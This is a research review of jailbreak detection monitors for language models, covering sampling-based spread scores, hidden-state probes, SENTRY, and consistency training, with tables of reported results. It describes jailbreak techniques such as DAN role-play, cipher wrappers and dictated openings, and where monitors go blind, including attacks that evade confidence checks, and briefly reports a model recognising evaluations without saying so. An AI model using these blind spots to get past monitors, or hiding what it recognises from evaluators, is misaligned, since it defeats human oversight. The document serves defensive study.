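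DoubtProbe (June 2026) tests whether a prompt keeps its information when it is taken apart and rebuilt. One model call extracts the request's contents into a structured summary, and another rebuilds the request from that summary without seeing the original. A third compares the two versions for missing or weakened information. Many jailbreaks scatter a harmful request across code, lists or symbols, and the summary may fail to capture how the pieces fit together. The rebuilt request is then vaguer than the original, which DoubtProbe treats as evidence of concealment. A separate call checks the prompt for harmful intent, and the system blocks the request if either check finds a problem.

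With Qwen2.5, DoubtProbe lowered average attack success from 23.7% to 3.3%. It wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of hard benign prompts. When Yin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B instead, DoubtProbe wrongly refused 6.8% of ordinary instructions.

They also tested each check alone:

| Defense | Average attack success | Code-based attacks | PAIR | DAN role-play prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
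| None | 23.7% | 15.2% | 45.1% | 42.8% |
| Rebuilding only | 10.8% | 0.4% | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| Reading for intent only | 6.0% | 8.7% | 4.9% | 32.6% |
| Both | 3.3% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 24.9% |

Rebuilding nearly eliminated the code-based attacks but had almost no effect on DAN prompts, which tell the model to play a character that can "do anything now". These prompts are fluent text, so a summary can preserve them well. Reading for intent did better on average, which agrees with the earlier evidence that judging content is more effective than looking for inconsistency. The consistency check still helps by catching disguised harmful requests that reading for intent misses.

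### Harmless prompts that depend on exact wording

Slightly changing a harmless prompt can also alter its meaning. In a request to debug a program, one wrong character can introduce a new bug. Changing a digit in a dose or a date changes the correct answer, so a model that is working properly gives different answers.

Suppose a prompt contains a ten-digit account number. If a monitor changes 10% of the characters at random, each variant has only about a 35% chance of leaving the number intact, and at least one of eight variants will almost certainly contain a wrong number. At JailGuard's basic rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of the eight contains a wrong number is still about one in three.

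Rewriting whole sentences avoids stray characters but creates other errors. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, translating a jailbreak into another language and back turned the name of its character, AIM, into "end" and reversed a statement that the character can't do something. The same errors in a harmless prompt could easily produce a false alarm. Among the single changes Zhang and colleagues tested, translation caused false alarms on 21% of harmless questions and synonym replacement on 28%. These changes also worked best against some of the long, template-based jailbreaks, so an operator can't simply drop them.

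The harmless questions in that test came from general instruction datasets. A coding assistant or a medical service would receive far more prompts that depend on exact wording, so its false alarm rate could be much higher.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments directly shows whether disturbance is better than repetition. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison did not include sending the unchanged prompt eight times and applying the same divergence formula. Some of the disagreement that JailGuard detected may have come from random sampling, which plain repetition would also have revealed. The GCG results are the best evidence that disturbance adds something, because that attack was highly reliable when unchanged but easily broken by small changes. However, those results come from 2023 models and a type of attack whose odd-looking text is easy to spot by other means. Robey and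 colleagues found that a filter for improbable text also reduced GCG's success to near zero.

A fair test would use attacks that succeed on a given model, along with hard benign prompts and prompts that depend on exact wording, and give both methods the same number of answers. It could also measure whether the two scores work better together, for example by subtracting the repetition score from the disturbance score. Eight different poems score 2.08 nats whether the monitor repeats the prompt or alters it, so subtraction would give zero and remove the false alarm. A reliable jailbreak that fails on half of its variants might score zero on repetition and 0.69 on disturbance, so its alarm would remain. Subtraction would require twice as many answers, and it wouldn't help with the account number, where altering the prompt changes the correct answer.

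## Can a single pass replace many samples?

A monitor that compares ten sampled answers needs ten generations for every prompt, so several research groups have tried to get the same warning from a single pass, in which the model processes the prompt once. The monitor can then use the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, and its probabilities for the next token. Some methods use these to predict how much sampled answers would differ. Others measure a different kind of uncertainty or are trained to recognize harmful prompts.

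### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced the first method of this kind in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, as a cheaper way to detect hallucinations. They trained each probe in four steps:

1. Generate one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and save a hidden state from the end of the prompt or the end of the answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculate their semantic entropy by counting.
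3. Label the question "high" or "low", using the cutoff that keeps the scores in each group closest to that group's average.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples, and a probe that reads the end of the prompt doesn't need a generated answer either. The training labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

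The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95 in the later layers, and did slightly worse when they read the prompt alone. Kossen and colleagues checked that the probes responded to real changes in entropy. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell from its earlier cluster around 0.9, even though the probe was trained on questions without passages.

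These probes do estimate spread, but they can rely on features of the question that only correlate with it. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, a probe for Llama 2 7B did very well even at early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, which limits how many meanings the samples can have. A probe could score well just by detecting yes-or-no questions.

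On question sets they hadn't seen in training, the probes detected hallucinations better than probes trained directly on correctness. The average advantage was between 2 and 11 AUROC points, depending on the model and answer length. Sampling still did better than either kind of probe.

A perfect semantic entropy probe would also have the same blind spots as the score it predicts. It would predict low entropy for a reliable jailbreak if the compliant answers all match, and high entropy for the request for a poem.

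### A probe for jailbreaks

Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) adapted the idea in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, published in May. Their probe is a small neural network that reads hidden states from several layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct just before the model starts to answer. They report an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7% on 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts. Calling every prompt harmful would have given an accuracy of 58%. They also report that the probe uses 100 times less computation than defenses that sample repeatedly.

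Whether this probe measures spread depends on what it learned to predict. The paper's abstract describes the target as "safety-aware entropy scores derived from clustered model responses", without giving a formula. There is more than one way to weight entropy by safety, and the choice matters most for reliable jailbreaks. One option would be to multiply each group's term by a weight w that reflects how harmful its answers are:

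−Σ w(c) p(c) ln p(c), for all groups c

If all ten answers are the same harmful answer, they form one group with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score is zero whatever the weight. A monitor could instead add the average harm, Σ w(c) p(c), to the ordinary entropy. The reliable jailbreak would then get a high score, but all of it would come from the added term, which measures how harmful the content is. The monitor could get the same number from a single answer.

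The probe was probably using other information besides disagreement between refusals and compliance, which could hardly produce an AUROC of 0.989 by itself. In Larsen's data, the least consistent model's answers received differing labels on 24% of plain harmful requests when it was sampled five times. If harmless prompts never got mixed answers, those 24% would rank above every harmless prompt and the other 76% would tie with them, for an AUROC of 0.62. Real attacks can produce more disagreement, but even the most mixed combination estimated from Feng and colleagues' data, at 59%, would give only 0.80.

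Low spread among outputs may indicate a harmful prompt. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they developed *LightDefense*, which makes a model more likely to refuse when its uncertainty is low. They altered each prompt several times and defined uncertainty as one minus the average similarity of the outputs, so their score still needs several answers. The score had a −0.86 correlation with harmfulness, as rated by Google's Perspective API. An attack prompt asking for a guide to creating fake news scored 0.32, while a similar request about ordinary news scored 0.76.

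Yang and colleagues suggest that harmful prompts use specific, unambiguous language that leaves the model less uncertain. Uniform refusals could also explain the lower uncertainty, since ordinary requests tend to get more varied answers. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt could therefore learn to treat low spread as a warning sign, and would then be likely to flag harmless questions that have only one right answer.

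### Did the probe learn spread or topic?

A simpler explanation is that the probe recognizes harmful topics, or the style of the datasets the harmful prompts came from. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem by training classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

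Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. But the classifiers recognized only between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. One of the worst results came from Llama 3.1 70B, where a classifier with 99.4% accuracy on prompts from the training collections recognized only 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts.

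Wang and colleagues then tested what the classifiers had learned. A simple statistical model that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar data, so high accuracy there didn't require any understanding of harm. They also had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping the grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. Dangerous-sounding words also caused false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe but hard-to-classify prompts in the XSTest collection.

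Classifiers that read base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, were also about 99% accurate on familiar data and failed about as badly on new data. A probe can therefore separate two sets of prompts almost perfectly in a model with no safety training to cause a conflict, so a high AUROC for the jailbreak probe doesn't show that jailbreaks create indecision.

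These failures may not fully apply to Yigit and colleagues' probe. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful and harmless labels, using at most 500 prompts from each collection, whereas Yigit and colleagues trained on entropy scores and used far more prompts. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on entropy transferred better to new questions.

Two checks would help show whether the probe tracks disagreement or only detects harmful topics. The first is to train the same network on harmful and benign labels instead of entropy scores. If it did equally well on new collections, the entropy scores would have added nothing. The second is to test whether, among harmful prompts alone, the probe's score rises with the measured spread of the model's answers. A topic detector would give all of these prompts high scores, including those the model always refuses.

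A probe may also miss jailbreaks because of where it reads. *Before the Last Token* tested probes that read the end of the prompt in three instruction-tuned models and were trained only on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. The probes caught most plain harmful requests but missed many jailbreaks, in which signs of harm can be spread over earlier tokens. Yigit and colleagues' probe also reads just before the answer, though it combines several layers. Training on jailbreaks could help, but it may only teach a probe to recognize those jailbreaks. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert* that existing detectors mainly rely on jailbreak templates from their training data, and that few studies test them on unfamiliar ones.

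Information about harm was available in the models that Wang and colleagues studied. When asked whether a prompt was safe, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on the two harmful collections and 99.8% on ordinary instructions. The test didn't include disguised requests, but it suggests that one extra call asking about a prompt's content could be more reliable than a probe trained on a narrow set of prompts.

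### SENTRY: uncertainty over ten tokens

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) introduces SENTRY, a detector that requires no training. The team includes some of the researchers who first linked obfuscated requests to higher entropy. SENTRY has the model write the first ten tokens of one answer, always choosing the most likely token, and measures how uncertain the model was about them. It needs token probabilities but no hidden states, so in principle it could work with a commercial model whose interface provides those probabilities.

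The score is called TokenSAR. For an answer s with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, written in response to a prompt x, it is:

TokenSAR(s, x) = −Σ R(tᵢ) ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens, x), for all tokens tᵢ in s

R(tᵢ) is the token's importance. SENTRY removes the token from its sentence, measures the similarity between the shortened sentence and the original, and subtracts that similarity from 1. It then rescales these values to add up to 1 across the answer. A token whose removal changes the meaning gets more weight than a filler word.

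Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and importance weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 0.02 + 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.48. With equal weights it would be 0.34, because the uncertain token would count for less.

SENTRY generates only one answer, so its TokenSAR score doesn't measure how much answers vary in meaning. The score rises when the model splits probability between "Sure" and "Certainly", even though the choice doesn't change the meaning.

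Rubenbauer and colleagues tested SENTRY on 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 harmful requests in a jailbreak wrapper. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores in each group. It also compares SENTRY's precision and recall with those of Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier.

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | SENTRY precision / recall | Llama Guard precision / recall |
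|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.15 |
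| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.91 / 0.85 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | Not reported | Not reported |

For Llama 3 8B, a jailbreak score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical token probability of 64%, compared with 86% for harmless prompts and 89% for plain harmful ones. Letting the model write up to 250 tokens gave nearly the same scores, so the first ten already contained most of the signal.

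The comparison with Llama Guard is less informative than it appears, because Llama Guard classifies text by its content and the first ten tokens of an answer often contain nothing harmful. Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs much more output. A fairer test would give it the complete answer.

### Refusal keywords and false alarms

SENTRY also searches the beginning of the answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", and treats a match as a failed attack. This check suits models with a standard refusal, but Mistral and Vicuna don't have one. The same search supplied the labels used to calculate precision and recall, so its mistakes also affect the measured performance. For Llama 3 8B, the labels were probably close to correct, because the search counted all 50 jailbreaks as successful and the researchers had found 47 successes when they judged the same attack by hand.

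The published precision figures appear to come from the entropy threshold alone. For Llama 3.2 3B, 47 jailbreaks succeeded, and a recall of 0.98 means SENTRY flagged 46 of them. A precision of 0.53 implies about 41 false alarms. The threshold is the third quartile of the harmless scores, so it flags about a quarter of the harmless prompts, or roughly 12 here. Only 3 jailbreaks failed, so most of the remaining false alarms must have been plain requests that the model refused. If the keyword check had cancelled those alarms, precision would have been close to 0.8.

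A second test used 600 prompts based on XSTest, a third of them wrapped in jailbreaks. SENTRY's F1 score for detecting successful jailbreaks was 0.77 to 0.82 on the four Llama models and 0.80 on Mistral, but 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon.

### Why SENTRY failed on Vicuna and Falcon

Falcon refused all 50 jailbreaks in the first test, and its confident refusals scored below its answers to harmless prompts. SENTRY would therefore miss these attempted attacks, but none produced an unsafe output. The Vicuna result is more serious because 96% of the jailbreaks succeeded by the keyword count, yet their average score was slightly below that of harmless prompts. SENTRY caught only a third of the answers it was meant to detect, while Llama Guard caught 85%, even with ten tokens.

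Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute the failure to Vicuna's weak safety training, which would leave little to conflict with a harmful request. But the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the plain harmful requests, more than Vicuna's 86%, and Mistral complied with 62%. Jailbreaks still raised both models' scores to between five and seven times the harmless level. If conflict with safety training caused the higher scores, these two models' scores should have risen much less.

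The size of the increase is also hard to explain by a single choice between refusing and complying. Suppose the first token is equally likely to be "Sorry" or "Sure", and every later token is certain once the first is chosen. If ten tokens were weighted equally, the first would add 0.07 to the score. The gap between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests on Llama 3 8B was 0.32, and the first token would need almost half of the total weight to account for it. The uncertainty was more likely spread over several tokens.

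The wrapper itself is a plausible cause. For most models, it included instructions to play an unrestricted character who uses slang, to communicate in a "cipher code", and to avoid common words such as "it" and "as". It also had color names scattered through the text. All 50 jailbreaks for a given model used the same wrapper, so the test covered 50 requests but only one attack per model. With the DeepSeek model, the first and third quartiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, which would happen if the model began most of its answers with the same ten tokens regardless of the request. The harmless prompts had no wrapper, so the test can't separate the effect of a conflict with safety training from the effect of unusual wording.

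### What the first token can show

The first token can still be useful, because one pass gives its exact probabilities. In the earlier example, a model opens with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time. If the opening determines the outcome, p is 0.2 and the entropy over the two outcomes is 0.50 nats. Ten samples could only estimate these values, and 11% of the time all ten would be refusals. In such cases, the first-token signal comes closer than the others to measuring how split the model is between refusing and complying.

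Two detectors use the start of the answer. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) adds a short affirmative instruction before the user's prompt and measures the model's confidence in its first token. Confidence tends to be lower for jailbreaks, and the added instruction widens the gap. The detector also rescales the probabilities with a temperature setting, which requires no further pass, and raises an alarm if confidence falls below a threshold. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the probabilities of the first few tokens and doesn't need a second language model as a judge.

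Confidence in one token doesn't measure the probability of compliance, though. If "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here" are equally likely, confidence is only 0.33 even if the model always complies. An attack that dictates the opening words could push confidence towards 1 and so evade a detector that looks for low confidence. A monitor could estimate p more directly by adding up the probabilities of known refusal openings and of known compliant ones. That would fix the problem with synonyms but not with dictated openings, because a model can still refuse after a compliant opening. Rubenbauer and colleagues saw models begin with the phrase an attacker had demanded and then refuse.

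### Uncertainty while the model reads the prompt

*What Intermediate Layers Know* measures uncertainty before the model starts its answer. For each prompt token, it takes the hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's final output step to it. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a provisional prediction of the next token. The entropy of each prediction is then calculated, giving a sequence with one value per prompt token.

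Their best feature on Llama and Qwen, monotonicity, is the share of steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. For example, if that direction is downward and the entropies are 5.0, 4.2, 4.5, 3.9 and 3.1, three of the four steps go down and the score is 0.75. Monotonicity is based on how predictable the prompt is and uses no sampled answers, so it doesn't measure spread either.

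Monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7b, across six pairings of harmful and ordinary prompts. When the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with JailbreakBench's benign ones, which resemble harmful requests, the mean fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. On Llama and Qwen, a random harmful prompt outscored a random one of these benign prompts only about 35% of the time, so a monitor would flag the benign prompts more often. For instance, a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste had an entropy trend like that of a harmful request.

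The researchers call this a diagnostic result, not a failure, because most benign prompts in everyday use are routine requests. They also conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful. That is a serious limitation for an operator, because hard benign prompts are where a monitor most needs to improve on a list of suspicious words.

The experiment also provides little evidence about jailbreaks or safety training. Its harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist largely of direct requests, and the researchers didn't check whether any of the prompts produced a harmful answer. Unlike the Qwen version, the Llama and Gemma versions tested were base models, so they had no trained habit of refusing that the prompts could conflict with.

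Much of the signal may come from surface features. On Llama, monotonicity already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, close to its 0.941 at layer 22. At the first layer, the highest entropy in the prompt gave 0.930. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length and wording affect entropy, and leave a comparison with simple length and word-based detectors to future work.

### Probes in production

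AI companies use single-pass monitors, but the best-documented ones detect harmful content rather than predict the spread among sampled outputs. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes probes developed by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both companies' designs run a cheap probe first and send suspicious cases to a larger language model. DeepMind's probes matched or outperformed a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of traffic to Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash for everything.

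DeepMind's probes read only the user's input, which suits them to detecting attempted attacks. Anthropic's probes focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and read both the input and the output, so they can also take into account what the model wrote.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Anthropic researchers, found that probes monitoring text as it is produced often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so a legitimate question that mentions a dangerous substance can raise an alarm. The team changed the training so that several tokens have to support the same conclusion.

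Anthropic is also developing tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, helped reveal in pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes recognized an evaluation without saying so.

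## Does the signal weaken as models are trained to answer consistently?

How much a model's answers vary depends on how its developer trained it, so a spread monitor that works on one version may fail on the next. Most developers train models to prefer some answers over others, and researchers have begun training them to respond the same way with or without a jailbreak. Their studies measured how often attacks succeed, but not how much repeated answers to the same jailbreak differ after this training. The best measurements of spread before and after training come from factual questions.

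### Preference training and uniform answers

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for the second stage, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other.

Liu, cited earlier for finding that models often repeat one answer to TruthfulQA questions, also tested which training stage causes this repetition. The table covers 200 of those questions, with ten samples each. Tulu 3's last stage includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

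| Starting model | Training stage | Questions with a single cluster | Average clusters | Average semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | Released chat version | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 2.17 |
| Mistral 7B | Example answers | 1.5% | 8.63 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | Example answers, then DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 | 1.90 |
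| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Example answers | 0.0% | 9.02 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Example answers, DPO and verifiable rewards (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 | 2.17 |

Training made Qwen's answers far more uniform but hardly affected Tulu's, so an operator would have to measure the effect on each model.

Liu grouped these answers by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared, which measures wording more than meaning. When Liu let Qwen write up to 200 tokens instead of 40, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster dropped from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts overlap less. Refusals are usually short and formulaic, so they may be more uniform than the factual answers.

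Uniform answers also don't fully explain why spread did so badly at detecting errors in Liu's tests. When Liu grouped Qwen's answers by entailment, only 6% to 9% of questions had a single cluster, so most questions produced some disagreement. Yet semantic entropy still had an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

Liu argues that token entropy survives training better than the spread among sampled answers does. On questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster, token entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.603, against 0.5 for sampling. The stage-by-stage figures support the claim less strongly. Token entropy fell to 66% of its base level after DPO, while Zephyr's average semantic entropy was still at 87%. If both figures describe the same models, training reduced token entropy more.

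### Reasoning models

Developers train models with verifiable rewards mainly to improve mathematical reasoning and programming. *Back to Basics* (2026) found that GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, keeps reinforcing the answers a model is already most confident in, until the model's entropy collapses. Liu cites an earlier analysis in which such training raised token entropy but made the final answers less varied. A reasoning model could therefore reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning, and a monitor that compares only final answers would find no disagreement.

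Total entropy can't show whether attempts use several strategies or word one strategy in several ways. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore separates successful attempts from failed ones, then groups the successful ones by strategy. The earlier split of entropy between refusals and compliant answers does the same for jailbreaks.

Developers can also design training to keep disagreement informative. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward that draws correct answers into one cluster and leaves incorrect ones scattered. A safety version would make refusals uniform and leave harmful answers varied. But a developer who could identify harmful answers during training would probably train the model not to give them.

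### Teaching a model to ignore the jailbreak

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two ways of making a model respond to a wrapped prompt, one with a jailbreak added, as it would to the plain request. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. Ask the model the plain harmful request and save its refusal.
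2. Wrap the same request in a jailbreak, such as a role-play, and keep the pair only if the model complies with the wrapped version.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved refusal in response to the wrapped version.

The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the plain one, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. It does not train the model's answers directly.

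The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. The benign prompts are all hard ones, so they aren't typical of everyday use.

| Measure | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Attack success, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

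BCT stopped most of the attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. This drawback was smaller for Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% and left the XSTest figure unchanged at 93.0%.

A model can respond consistently to two prompts even if its samples for each prompt disagree. For example, if a model refuses 70% of the time with or without the jailbreak, ten samples from either prompt would include both refusals and compliance 97% of the time. BCT should still reduce spread on the attacks it stops, because its training targets are all refusals. Irpan and colleagues suggest, but didn't measure, that BCT may also encourage less varied responses than ACT. They had noticed that the ACT model more often stayed in character while avoiding the harmful content.

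The training could more directly weaken detection by prompt disturbance. JailGuard and similar methods work because a jailbreak's success depends on its wording, but BCT teaches the model to give the same response whatever wrapper surrounds the request.

### Training on the model's own answers

BCT fine-tunes on refusals saved in advance. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model answer the wrapped prompt afresh at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the plain request and scores each token of that answer. The penalty for a token is

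δ = ln p(token | wrapped prompt, model in training) − ln p(token | plain prompt, teacher)

where both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.6 on the wrapped prompt, while the teacher gives it 0.01 on the plain one. The penalty is ln(0.6 / 0.01), or 4.1, so training makes that opening less likely. The average penalty reaches zero only when the two distributions match. In theory, then, the trained model would keep whatever spread the original had on the plain request, which for most harmful requests is close to none.

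Before training, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time on three models. The on-policy method reduced this to between 0% and 1%, and BCT to between 0% and 4%. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each version. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, along with accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems.

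| Model | Attack success: before / BCT / on-policy | MATH-500: before / BCT / on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% / 16.9% / 0% | 89.2% / 87.6% / 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 12.0% / 1.2% | 80.8% / 57.4% / 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 0% / 0% | 90.6% / 6.8% / 88.4% |

BCT's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the training also destroyed most of the model's ability to do math. The on-policy version avoided that collapse, but Qwen3-8B still lost more than 21 points, too large a loss to call minimal. Han and colleagues report that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse many more harmless requests, but they don't give this refusal rate for either method after jailbreak training.

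The attack results don't show whether the surviving jailbreaks work reliably. Most of the 40 attempts used different prompts, so a success in one of them is weak evidence of how often any one prompt would succeed if repeated. The target also answered at temperature 0 during the attacker's training, which removes nearly all random variation.

### Rewarding confidence

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, found a difference in confidence between safe and harmful answers, then used that difference to train the models. They collected answers to 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each of four models and averaged the token entropy over each answer. The table shows these averages before training. It also shows the share of attacks blocked before and after training, averaged over 20 kinds of attack.

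| Model | Token entropy, safe answers | Token entropy, harmful answers | Attacks blocked before | Attacks blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

Models were less certain when they complied with a jailbreak than when they refused, which gives some support to the idea behind a spread monitor. But the scores for the two groups overlap. If the scores were normally distributed, the reported effect sizes would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66 to 0.76.

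Token entropy is not the same as disagreement across samples, though, and the comparison leaves out ordinary helpful answers. Refusals use a few stock phrases, while almost any detailed answer gives the model more choices of wording. Harmful answers could therefore have higher token entropy simply because they are detailed.

Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning trains a model on prompts without safety labels. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is the negative of its average token entropy. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if three refusals each have an entropy of 0.5 and one compliant answer has 1.1, each refusal scores +0.5 and the compliant answer scores −1.5, so the update makes the refusals more likely.

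Training a model to answer consistently may remove the disagreement that a monitor needs. When Shen and colleagues trained models this way, entropy fell quickly as the block rate rose. They stopped after 30 steps because further training added little safety and caused more refusals of harmless requests. As a check, they rewarded high entropy instead, and the block rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 72.1%.

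The reward doesn't check whether an answer is safe. If a jailbreak produced three confident compliant answers and one hesitant refusal, the same calculation would make compliance more likely. Attack success fell so far that such cases must have been uncommon in training, but they could leave a few jailbreaks that work almost every time.

### Uniform answers that aren't safe

In a medical imaging study, consistency training made models' answers more uniform without grounding them better in the images. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether an image showed a particular finding. They asked each question in its original form and five rewordings, and counted a flip if any rewording changed the answer. They then asked again without the image.

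The table shows the results for Google's MedGemma on 98 questions. The two trained versions learned to give matching answers to reworded questions. Training adjusted five of the model's layers in one version and all 34 in the other.

| Version | Questions with a flip | Consistent, and unchanged without the image | Share of consistent answers unchanged without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 25.5% | 45% |
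| Five layers trained | 20.4% | 58.2% | 73% |
| All layers trained | 4.1% | 78.6% | 82% |

The middle column would rise somewhat just because more answers became consistent. The last column corrects for this and still rises, so the additional consistency came largely from answers that didn't depend on the X-ray. On a second dataset, consistent answers that didn't depend on the image had lower entropy than inconsistent ones that did. A monitor that looks for uncertainty would therefore have passed the answers that ignored the image and flagged some that used it.

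A yes-or-no answer can stay the same by chance, but Sadanandan and Behzadan also replaced the images with random ones, and 78% to 97% of these answers still didn't change. Another model, LLaVA-Rad, didn't follow the pattern. Training reduced its flips on the first dataset from 31% to 22%, and the share of its answers that were consistent but unchanged without the image also fell, from 65% to 56%.

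A safety-trained model could take a similar shortcut by refusing whenever a prompt contains an obvious danger word. It would always refuse blatant requests and always comply with disguised requests that avoid those words. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only examples where the original response to the plain request was safe.

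### Which jailbreaks survive?

Suppose training reduces the average success rate of 1,000 attack prompts to 3%. The attacks that still work could do so reliably or only occasionally, and the average wouldn't show which. The table applies the earlier two-outcome model to both cases, with five samples per prompt and an alarm whenever some samples refuse and others comply.

| Attacks that still work | Harmful answers delivered | Prompts flagged | Harmful answers delivered without an alarm |
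|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, each working 30% of the time | 30 | 83 | Fewer than 1 |
| 30 prompts, each working 99% of the time | 30 | 1 or 2 | 29 |

In the first case, the monitor becomes more useful because the remaining jailbreaks stand out against uniform refusals. In the second, the monitor is nearly useless, even though users receive the same number of harmful answers.

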